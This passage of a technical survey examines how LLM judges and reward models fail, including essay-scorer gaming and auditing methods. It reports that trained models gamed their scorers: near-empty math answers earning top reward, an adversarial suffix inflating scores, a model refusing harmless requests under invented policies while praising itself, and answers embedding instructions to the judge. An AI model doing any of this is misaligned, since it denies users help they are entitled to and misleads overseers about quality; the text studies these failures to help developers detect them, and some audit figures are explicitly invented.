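Without a reference, agreement with the experts was much lower on questions that the judge had answered wrongly. A human reference restored most of the agreement, so the judges mainly lacked the right answer, although those questions may also be harder to grade. A judge that checked each step independently would have depended less on being given the answer. Still, three of the four judges agreed with the experts better than chance on questions they couldn't answer, so they must have detected some errors or used other cues.

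The researchers also edited the human references to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa when grading single answers was 0.69 with the original human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong one. A reference from a different question did little harm, with a kappa of 0.50. The judges mostly followed the wrong reference and rejected right answers, though they sometimes identified the mistake and disregarded the reference. Wrong references also occur in practice. Of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

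References written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61. A developer can therefore save effort by checking machine-written references instead of writing them from scratch.

Judges can also fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones. The judges' task was to grade by the reference, so they should have accepted answers that matched the wrong reference and rejected those that matched the original. The table shows their accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

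| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. This error nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's mistaken belief, and it was worse for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These patterns are good evidence that the judges relied on recall, since the questions have no steps to check.

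Writing out reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Some random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper, so a judge might reasonably have rejected them. Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, which seems too broad because GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of their four datasets.

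The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment followed wrong references, while most of Lee and colleagues' judges resisted them. The type of question may explain the difference. Many of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions require a calculation, and a judge is unlikely to have memorized the result, whereas textbook science facts are much easier to remember.

### New problems

A judge that only recalls results should fail on new problems. Zhang and colleagues trained generative verifiers to check simple word tasks, such as sorting a list alphabetically. The training lists had two to four words, and the test lists had five or six. When the verifier chose among several answers, it picked a right one almost as often as a perfect verifier would. It can't have done this by recalling answers to the training lists, but it could have sorted the words itself and compared its result with each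 answer.

The researchers also took verifiers trained only on grade-school math and tested them on harder subjects. On abstract algebra questions, a language model was right 37.9% of the time without selection, 50.0% when a scalar reward model picked the best of 32 answers, and 53.5% when a generative verifier did. On elementary math, the generative verifier's advantage over the scalar model was only half a percentage point. The test questions were public, so some of them may have been in the underlying models' training data.

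A judge that writes explanations can still rely on familiar prompts. The judges that Singh and colleagues fine-tuned also learned to write explanations, but nearly all did worse on unseen math problems.

### Scalar and reasoning scorers on the same tests

*Skill-RM* (2026) compares both kinds of scorer on three benchmarks of paired or grouped answers. In its own method, a Qwen language model follows a packaged set of grading instructions.

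| Scorer | Kind | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| RM-R1, 32B | reasoning | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.1% |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-27B | reasoning | 85.0% | 91.5% | 82.1% |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5-122B | reasoning | 82.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% |

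The best scalar reward model, a Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters, nearly matches the best reasoning scorers. But it came last in Luo and colleagues' competition on rewritten prompts.

JudgeBench is also harder on judges that compare two answers than on scalar reward models. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't contradict itself when the order changes, and random scores would be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for a comparing judge that guesses. Results from different papers may not be comparable. Song and colleagues list 78.4% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 on JudgeBench, 22 points more than the table above, possibly because the two evaluations handled the order of the answers differently.

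Comparisons that change only the amount of reasoning avoid most of these problems. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when it gave a verdict without explanation and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. On coding, its score rose from 83% to 100%, while four of the five scalar reward models in the study scored exactly 50%. More reasoning clearly helped, but this doesn't show that the judges checked the steps, because more reasoning would also help a judge that solved the problem itself.

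The advantage of generative judges depends on the task. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that scalar reward models did best overall on long answers, but generative ones did better on math reasoning, where most scalar models were right only about 70% of the time. In Zhou and Li's tests of whether scorers adapt to different prompts, generative scorers did especially badly on writing.

Even on questions with checkable answers, a generative reward model isn't always better than a scalar one. Song and colleagues list two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, each trained on 237,000 examples. On one set of such questions, the scalar model was right 66.7% of the time and the generative one 59.8%. On the original RewardBench, the generative model scored 86.0% and the scalar one 81.7%.

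### Frontier models as judges of proofs

A proof has no final number to compare, but a judge can still compare it with another proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution to each olympiad problem and a candidate proof that experts had graded from 0 to 7. A proof passed if it scored at least 6. The table covers 200 candidate proofs.

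| Judge | Same pass/fail decision as experts | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Fails every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

The differences among the four models are within the margin of error, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The two more expensive models were better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel cites earlier work in which cheaper models trail by about 10% in accuracy when they have no reference solution. He suggests that a reference leaves the judge less to work out for itself. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' results, although the experiments with and without references used different proofs.

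Even when Grayzel passed a proof only if three cheap models all accepted it, experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

Ospanov and colleagues made a harder test by adding subtle errors to correct proofs of six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Because most of each proof still reads like the official solution, a judge that relies on an answer template should give it too many points. Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs, and their agreement with each other had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 language models agreed with the experts that closely, but with so few proofs, a small difference in kappa would not mean much.

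A newer model came closer to experts on a less exact task. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three experts scored 72 research ideas. Averaged over six criteria, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The model agreed with the experts less than they agreed among themselves on only one criterion, soundness, which is also the closest of the six to verification.

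### What unit tests and proof assistants leave to the judge

An exact checker is a program that applies fixed rules and has no learned weights. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Neither rewards length, style or a familiar prompt.

Exact checkers only test what someone has specified. Code can pass every unit test and still fail on an input the tests leave out. A program that compares final answers would accept solution D to the shirt problem. It may also reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Tan and colleagues found such cases while building JudgeBench, so they also had a language model grade the answers and dropped those where it disagreed with the program.

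*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that rule-based checking depends on well-structured reference answers, which many subjects don't have. It instead uses a learned verifier to compare free-form answers with a reference. This brings back some of the weaknesses of learned scorers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that some judges accepted replies with no content even when given a reference answer.

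The difficult part of using a proof assistant is translating the problem into a formal statement. Lean would accept a proof that 40 × 1.2 = 48, the calculation in solution B, but that equation doesn't represent the shirt prompt. Someone first has to express the prompt as "find x such that 0.8x = 40." *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes this difficulty in a system that uses Lean to check solutions step by step. Lean verifies the proofs, but a language model writes the statements to be proved and selects the cases they cover. A person or a learned judge still has to compare those statements with the original prompt.

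## Answers written to win a high score

Most of the tests described so far use answers that weren't written to get a high score. A scorer that agrees closely with human graders on ordinary answers can still fail once writers know what it rewards. Testing companies have long dealt with this problem, because some students look for ways to raise their scores without writing better. Training a language model against a scorer automates the same search.

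### How a cue separates from quality

Suppose that length and quality, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.8 across ordinary essays, and that a scorer gives them equal weight:

score = 0.5 × quality + 0.5 × length

This scorer's scores correlate with quality at 0.95, which would be excellent for an essay scoring engine. But padding an essay until it is three standard deviations longer raises its score by 1.5 points without improving it. Length and quality went together because people with more to say wrote more, and padding breaks that connection. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging how well read people are by the size of their home libraries, when anyone can buy books by the foot.

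The tester needs essays by people who are trying to mislead the scorer. A larger test set of ordinary essays wouldn't reveal the weakness, because few of them would contain this kind of padding.

### Inviting experts to mislead e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), a study for ETS, Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked experts in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers then graded the same essays. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English, the readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%.

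*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that it was easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. Some essays received e-rater's top score of 6 but very low scores from human raters. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyze. The essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas or many literary allusions.

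The experts were trying to produce disagreement, so the 65% doesn't estimate e-rater's accuracy in a real exam. It does show that people who understood the engine could find its weak points without much trouble. In *Stumping e-rater*, a later summary, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay directly to human raters.

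### Essays without meaning

In 2014, Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three students built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of mostly grammatical nonsense, full of long and rare words. Perelman submitted BABEL essays to ETS's online practice test for the GRE, and 38 received scores from 4 to 6 on the six-point scale. Sixteen received a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the scoring engine's 1,000-word limit. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page also mentions an essay that received a 0 with a warning about its length, so ETS's existing filters caught at least one.

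Rare words alone may not raise a score much. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that this amounts to only ten words in a 200-word essay.

Cahill and colleagues repeated the BABEL test on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 essays for 100 prompts from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar gave lower scores on some tasks, but these were still much higher than the essays deserved.

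This probably happens because e-rater adds up its feature values without checking whether they are normal. In students' essays, rarer words go with better grades. The regression formula applies that relationship to any value, so an essay with a far rarer vocabulary than any student's gets even more credit.

The same abnormal values make BABEL essays easy to detect. Their values on e-rater's vocabulary feature didn't overlap with those of students' essays. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features, and it separated BABEL essays from students' essays without error on 41,260 test essays. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90 across all tasks. The paper's abstract gives the number as 76, which is the figure for one task. Human graders had given only one of the flagged essays a score above 1.

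### How well the safeguards work

ETS relies on human graders as well as filters. If e-rater and a human disagree widely on a GRE essay, a second human grades it and ETS drops the machine's score. BABEL essays aren't a realistic threat, because nobody can run the program in a test center. Perelman agrees, and calls the new filter a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He worries about students who learn to inflate their essays and memorize rare words. The filter probably wouldn't catch them.

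The small number of flagged essays therefore shows only that BABEL-like nonsense is rare. The classifier learned from no other kind of gaming, so it can't measure how common other kinds are.

The human grade is a better safeguard, but an imperfect one. ETS researchers had recommended using e-rater only to check the human grade on the GRE, but according to a later ETS description that Perelman quotes, the final score is the average of the two when they closely agree. A trick that raises e-rater's score slightly, without causing enough disagreement to bring in a second human grader, would still raise the final score.

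Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general filter that needs no examples of BABEL essays. It measures cohesion as the average similarity between numerical representations of every pair of content words in an essay. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive student essays. On the fifth, where students compared two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. The filter could catch other kinds of nonsense, but it would accept a well-written essay that a student had memorized.

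### Memorized essays with blanks

Memorized essays are a practical problem for Pearson, which runs an English exam for people applying to universities or for visas. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* that a memorized high-scoring essay fits only one prompt, and a large exam has too many prompts for a student to memorize an essay for each. Websites and test preparation companies therefore publish essays with blanks for the topic. Samant and colleagues call these templates, but "stock essay" is clearer, because an answer template belongs to one prompt and these essays fit many.

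ETS researchers suspected something similar on the GRE. On the issue task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did. In a passage that Perelman quotes, the researchers suggest that coaching schools have students memorize long pieces of text. Human graders may recognize these as somewhat off topic, while e-rater rewards their grammar and structure. Another possible cause, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the." Both explanations could be right, and the difference in scores isn't enough to distinguish between them.

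In a study of GRE essays, human raters treated stock text neutrally, while e-rater may have given it too much credit, according to a teacher's summary of the study, TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*.

Pearson's detector compares a response with the prompt and a list of known stock essays, and counts the words that match neither. A classifier uses these counts to decide whether the response relies heavily on memorized text. Human experts had labeled 55 of 106 test responses as relying heavily on such text. The classifier flagged 32 of those and missed 23. It flagged none of the other 51, but with so few responses, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

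The experts' labels are uncertain too. In a separate set of 4,000 responses, two raters agreed 77% of the time on whether a response used stock text. Samant and colleagues explain that a rater often recognizes a stock essay only after seeing nearly the same wording several times.

After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Recent responses and online forums showed that many test-takers had switched to new stock essays. Each update to the detector raised the detection rate, which then fell again as the advice online changed. Some of that advice improved, with videos telling students to address the question and write correct English.

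### Simulating gaming before an exam

A testing company can also look for weaknesses before students find them. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, took real short answers, changed them in ways that didn't improve their content, and scored them again. The effect of a change is the average increase in score:

lift = (1/N) Σᵢ [score(changed answer i) − score(original answer i)]

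Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source scoring engines that had done well in a public competition. They made answers longer, reused words from the prompt or added academic vocabulary. The engines varied greatly in how susceptible they were to these changes, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that a developer can't estimate an engine's susceptibility from its design alone.

*Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent, reports results for three engines on ten prompts. Repeating the answer raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by an average of 0.18 points, but the most effective combination of changes raised them by more than a point on four of the prompts. A tester who tried only repetition would have seriously underestimated how much the engine's scores could be inflated.

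The larger figures may be somewhat too high because the search covered 53 combinations and kept the best one for each prompt, and some of those will have scored best partly by luck. A tester can avoid this by choosing the combination on half of the answers and measuring its lift on the other half.

Essay scorers based on large language models need similar tests. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examines how such a system responds to features unrelated to the skill it is supposed to assess. A language model is more likely than e-rater to notice that a BABEL essay is meaningless. But experiments that train one model against another show that LLM judges accept some answers no student would think to submit.

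### Why training finds small weaknesses

Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone who wants to fool the scorer, because it reinforces high-scoring answers whatever the reason for their scores. The experiments described below use GRPO, a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. For an answer with reward rᵢ, the training signal is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / SD(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers, and the scorer gives them 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The last answer has an A of 1.73, and the others have −0.58. If the last answer gets 0.21 instead, all four values of A stay the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

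When a scorer rates answers almost equally, a slight preference for certain wording can therefore have a large influence. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a solution usually changed a process reward model's score by less than 0.1. That is reassuring if the scorer grades ordinary answers, but training can amplify much smaller differences.

### Elaborate mistakes and near-empty answers

Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the AIME 2024 math competition. The only reward came from a process reward model. One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the other the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The researchers recorded the average reward and the share of correct final answers throughout training.

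| Process reward model | Reward | Accuracy | Trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% | one sentence with no mathematics |

The paper's abstract describes the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which fits the Qwen run better than the Skywork one.

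In the Qwen run, the model learned to write only an opening sentence that promised a solution, because the reward was the lowest step score from an error-detecting model. A serious attempt with step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 receives 0.60. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no error, so it can receive a score near 1 without answering the prompt.

Training against Skywork's process reward model produced long solutions that looked like serious mathematics. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from AIME 2025. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

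(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content. But the content didn't necessarily improve, since accuracy stayed near zero during training. The solutions may simply have contained more of the calculations and intermediate results that the reward model scores highly. Rewording the untrained model's solutions too would have been a useful check. If their scores had also fallen, part of the 43% would come from the rewording itself rather than from anything the model learned.

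AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so a bad reward model isn't the only possible explanation for the low accuracy. The 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one problem. If every answer in a group is wrong, even a perfect verifier has no correct answer to reinforce. The experiment therefore can't show whether these reward models would improve accuracy on easier problems. It does show reward hacking, because rewards rose to 0.8 and 1.0 while the model solved almost none of the problems.

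### Training against reasoning judges

Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring an answer might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared them with judges that give a score immediately in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The answers were responses to general chatbot requests, which usually have no answer key. As the standard of quality, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained the judges, which were smaller Qwen3 models, to predict those scores. They also trained most of the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

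The researchers then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, using prompts not used in the judges' training. Both the judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 other prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained models |
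|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | poor by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | high |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, not imitated | 0.85 | poor by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, not imitated | 0.86 | poor by the end |

Nearly every trained model eventually received close to the maximum score from its own judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gpt-oss-120b's scores but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't either. Agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what would happen in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while the 4B reasoning judge, with slightly lower agreement, appeared to succeed.

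The apparent success was also reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by a Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the model refused a harmless request, invented a policy that prohibited it and praised its own refusal. Progress under gpt-oss-120b was slow until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 training steps, then became much faster, probably because the models had found effective tricks. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to include warnings about these refusals, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect them.

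The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. Another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two sets of prompts. It had learned to add instructions to the judge and praise for its own work to its answers. The two Qwen models trained against the reasoning judges did less well, so success also depended on which model was trained.

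Liu and colleagues found that training the smaller judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was essential for producing models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Imitation may have made the smaller judges better graders, but it may also have passed on gpt-oss-120b's weak points, in which case a model that learned to exploit a small judge would also have learned to exploit the large one. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, so shared weaknesses between LLM judges can't come only from this kind of imitation.

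The effect of longer reasoning is uncertain for a similar reason. gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to models trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning than to models whose judges wrote about 40 or 200. But gpt-oss-120b was vulnerable to the same trick, so we can't tell from its scores whether longer reasoning led to better answers or to more effective cheating.

### Training against rubrics

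A rubric lists what a good answer to a prompt should contain, which might make a judge harder to game. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14B judge, both when the judge was learning to score and when it was supplying rewards. Before fine-tuning, rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 0.42 to 0.61. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90, and models trained against the judge still learned to exploit it.

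A rubric can require a valid argument, but the judge still has to decide whether the answer contains one. Training can exploit errors in that decision as easily as errors in an overall score. The experiment tested rubrics only with a judge that didn't reason, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning judge would apply them more reliably.

### A trial run with a small model

A developer can test a scorer by training a small model against it before using it on an expensive one. The model should already solve some of the problems, perhaps a quarter of them, so that its accuracy can rise or fall. At regular intervals, it answers a fixed set of new prompts. The developer records the scorer's average reward and an independent measure of quality for the same answers. Here is an invented run on 500 math problems:

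| Training steps | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.68 | 36% |
| 300 | 0.81 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.93 | 22% |

Reward and accuracy rise together for the first 200 steps. The drop to 35% could be chance, since the standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, but the drop to 22% is far too large to be chance. The developer should stop training at about step 200, keep that version, and test it again on fresh problems, because the highest of several measured accuracies tends to be an overestimate.

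The independent measure is the most important choice in this test. For math, it can be an answer key plus expert checks of the reasoning in a sample of solutions. For chat, the developer needs people who compare answers from different stages of training without knowing which is which. Another LLM judge is cheaper, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reward and gpt-oss-120b's scores both kept rising while the answers became useless. Reading a few dozen answers at each stage would have exposed the problem.

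The trial also has to run long enough. In that experiment, a trial of 500 steps would have ended before the scores rose rapidly. Even a long trial can't rule out tricks that only a more capable model would find, so the developer should keep measuring quality independently during the main training run.

### Gaming that works on any prompt

Some ways of gaming a scorer exploit what it has learned about a particular prompt. A student might reproduce a memorized essay that fits the question, or a model might attach the well-known result of a math problem to invalid steps. Other ways work on almost any prompt, as stock essays and BABEL's nonsense did on e-rater. Only the prompt-dependent kind is evidence that the scorer relies on answer templates or recalled answers.

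Most of the gaming in these experiments seems to be the general kind. Liu and colleagues kept the judges' training prompts out of the later reinforcement learning, so the models couldn't have succeeded by exploiting what the judges had memorized about those prompts. The near-empty answer that got a high score from Qwen's process reward model could be given for any math problem.

Tiwari and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used the gradients of the smaller Skywork model to search for a 100-token sequence that would raise its scores for eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. Adding the sequence raised the average score to 0.95. It worked almost as well on new prompts, raising the average score for eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92.

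The same search had little effect on a larger Skywork model and didn't work on Qwen's process reward model. But reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's reward to 1.0 in only 100 steps, so a scorer that withstands one method of attack can fail quickly under another.

To measure both kinds of gaming, a developer can train two copies of a small model. One copy practices on prompts from the scorer's training data, and the other on similar prompts that the scorer hasn't seen. The developer then compares the scores of flawed answers before and after training, counting as flawed any answer that reaches the right result through a false step. The results might look like this:

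| Practice prompts | Flawed answers before | Flawed answers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the scorer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| In the scorer's training data | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Here, tricks that don't depend on familiar prompts account for an increase of about 0.30. If the two sets of prompts are equally difficult, the additional 0.12 suggests that the model also exploited answer templates or recalled answers. If the increases were the same, the developer would have no evidence that the scorer's memory of its prompts made it easier to exploit. The scorer could still be unsafe to train against, because the model could raise its score with tricks that work on unfamiliar prompts.

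## Reading the results together and choosing a repair

Most test results fit more than one of the five explanations, so a developer has to look at the pattern across tests. The table shows the results each explanation would produce on its own.

| What the scorer has learned | Unseen prompts | Prompt removed or swapped | Edited reasoning | Training against the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer template | accuracy falls | score falls under an unrelated prompt, but may stay high if only the numbers change | rejects correct solutions with unusual wording | flawed answers gain more on familiar prompts |
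| Recalled answer | accuracy falls | same as for a template | accepts false steps that end in the known result | flawed answers gain more on familiar prompts |
| Surface cues | little change | no change | ignores false steps, reacts to length and layout | padded or formatted answers win on any prompt |
| Internal consistency | little change | no change | catches contradictions, accepts coherent errors | coherent answers to the wrong question win on any prompt |
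| Verification | little change | score falls if the answer no longer fits the prompt | rejects false steps, accepts rewordings | score and quality rise together |

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers doesn't match any row, because it accepts false steps that end in the right answer but stays accurate on new prompts it can solve.

Real scorers are usually mixtures, so the size of each effect matters more than whether the scorer passed or failed.

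### A full audit

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on correctness labels for answers to 30,000 math problems. Its score is the estimated probability that an answer is right, and the developer accepts answers that score above 0.5. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

The developer starts with unseen prompts, using pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table compares the reward model with the language model it was built from, which the developer has prompted to act as a judge.

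| | Training problems | New problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Original language model | 61% | 60% | 1 point |

The effect of exposure is 9 − 1 = 8 points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 11. The reward model therefore retains some information about its training problems. But it also outperforms the original model by 19 points on new problems, and that improvement could come from surface cues, internal consistency or verification.

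To find out, the developer uses only new problems for the next two tests. In the first, the reward model scores pairs of solutions like A and C under both prompts. The two solutions have nearly the same wording, but each is correct for a different discount. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the correct solution higher half the time. The reward model does so 70% of the time, so it can't be relying on surface cues and consistency alone.

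The developer then edits 300 sound solutions that the reward model accepts. When the developer rewords them without changing their length, the reward model still accepts 97%. When the developer adds a false step that changes the result, it rejects 201 of the 300 (67%). When the same false steps appear in longer solutions with headings, it rejects only 120 (40%). The errors are identical, so the reward model must be missing some of them because of the length and layout.

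Finally, the developer trains a small language model against the reward model for 400 steps, using new problems. The average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.91, while the share of correct answers rises from 26% to 35% and then drops to 23%. The average answer grows from 150 words to 430. The developer also trains a second copy of the small model on the reward model's training problems. Scores for flawed answers rise by 0.36 for the first copy and 0.41 for the second, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so the small model has mostly learned tricks that work on any problem.

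The 8-point effect of exposure could still come from either answer templates or recalled answers. To decide between them, the developer needs pairs of answers that the two explanations rank in opposite orders. For the shirt problem, one such pair is:

- "20% of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 50." The result is familiar, but the wording isn't.
- "After the discount the shirt costs 80% of the old price. 40 / 0.8 = 48." The wording is familiar, but the result is wrong.

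Both answers contain a false calculation. A scorer that relies on a template gives the higher score to the answer with familiar wording, while one that relies on recalled answers gives it to the answer with the familiar result. The developer writes 200 such pairs for training problems and 200 for new ones. The reward model scores the answer with the right result higher in 81% of the pairs for training problems and 56% of those for new ones. The difference of 25 points has a 95% interval of 16 to 34, which suggests that the model relies on recalled answers. The 56% is within sampling error of 50%, the rate expected by chance, so there is little sign that the model solves new problems itself.

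The reward model does some real checking, but it has also memorized results for its training problems, and on any problem it misses errors in long, well-formatted answers. If the developer wants to use it for reinforcement learning on new problems, the weakness for long answers is more urgent, because it was exploited in the trial run.

### Which repair fits which diagnosis

| Finding | Repairs to try | Test to repeat |
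|---|---|---|
| Answer templates | more prompts, correct solutions by unusual routes | unseen prompts, rewording |
| Recalled answers | more prompts, right results with false steps labeled wrong | unseen prompts, false steps with the right result |
| Surface cues | answers from other prompts, sum-to-zero regularizer, causal decomposition, editing the scoring layer | answers that differ only in style |
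| Internal consistency | answers from other prompts, sound solutions to a changed prompt | swapped and changed prompts |
| Missed false steps | adversarial training | edited reasoning |
| Errors on new models' answers | retraining on fresh answers | answers by new models |

Researchers have measured the effects of most repairs for surface cues. The evidence for repairs that target templates and recalled answers comes more from reasoning about how training works than from direct experiments.

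### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A developer who can afford 80,000 graded answers could collect four for each of 20,000 prompts or two for each of 40,000. With only two answers per prompt, memorizing what a good answer to one prompt looks like helps on fewer training examples, so general rules become more useful. Bexte and colleagues saw a similar effect in essay scoring, where the benefit of pairing essays across prompts grew with the number of prompts.

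More answers per prompt can instead help with style, if they come from different writers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small network to predict a representation of the prompt from an answer, then tested whether the original answer gave a better prediction than a longer or more flattering rewrite. It did for 87.7% of 300 pairs after training on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, and for 83.3% after training on 80,000 prompts with one answer each. The difference is 13 pairs, which could be chance, and the network trained on more prompts did better on math (98% against 93%). The test also measured sensitivity to style rather than memory of prompts.

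Adding more prompts may not be enough to stop a scorer from recalling answers, because the stored result still predicts the label for every training prompt. The developer can make it a less reliable predictor by adding solutions that reach the right result through a false step and labeling them wrong. The developer can also change the numbers in a training prompt, so that the old answer is wrong for a nearly identical question.

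### Answers from other prompts

In ordinary preference data, both answers respond to the prompt, so a reward model doesn't have to use the prompt to choose between them. If the longer answer wins 80% of the pairs, the model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, address this by borrowing answers. They combine a prompt's two answers with four answers to two other, randomly chosen prompts. Six answers make 15 pairs:

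- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight pair an answer to this prompt with a borrowed one. The answer to this prompt wins, even if it lost the original comparison.
- Six pair two borrowed answers, and these count as ties.

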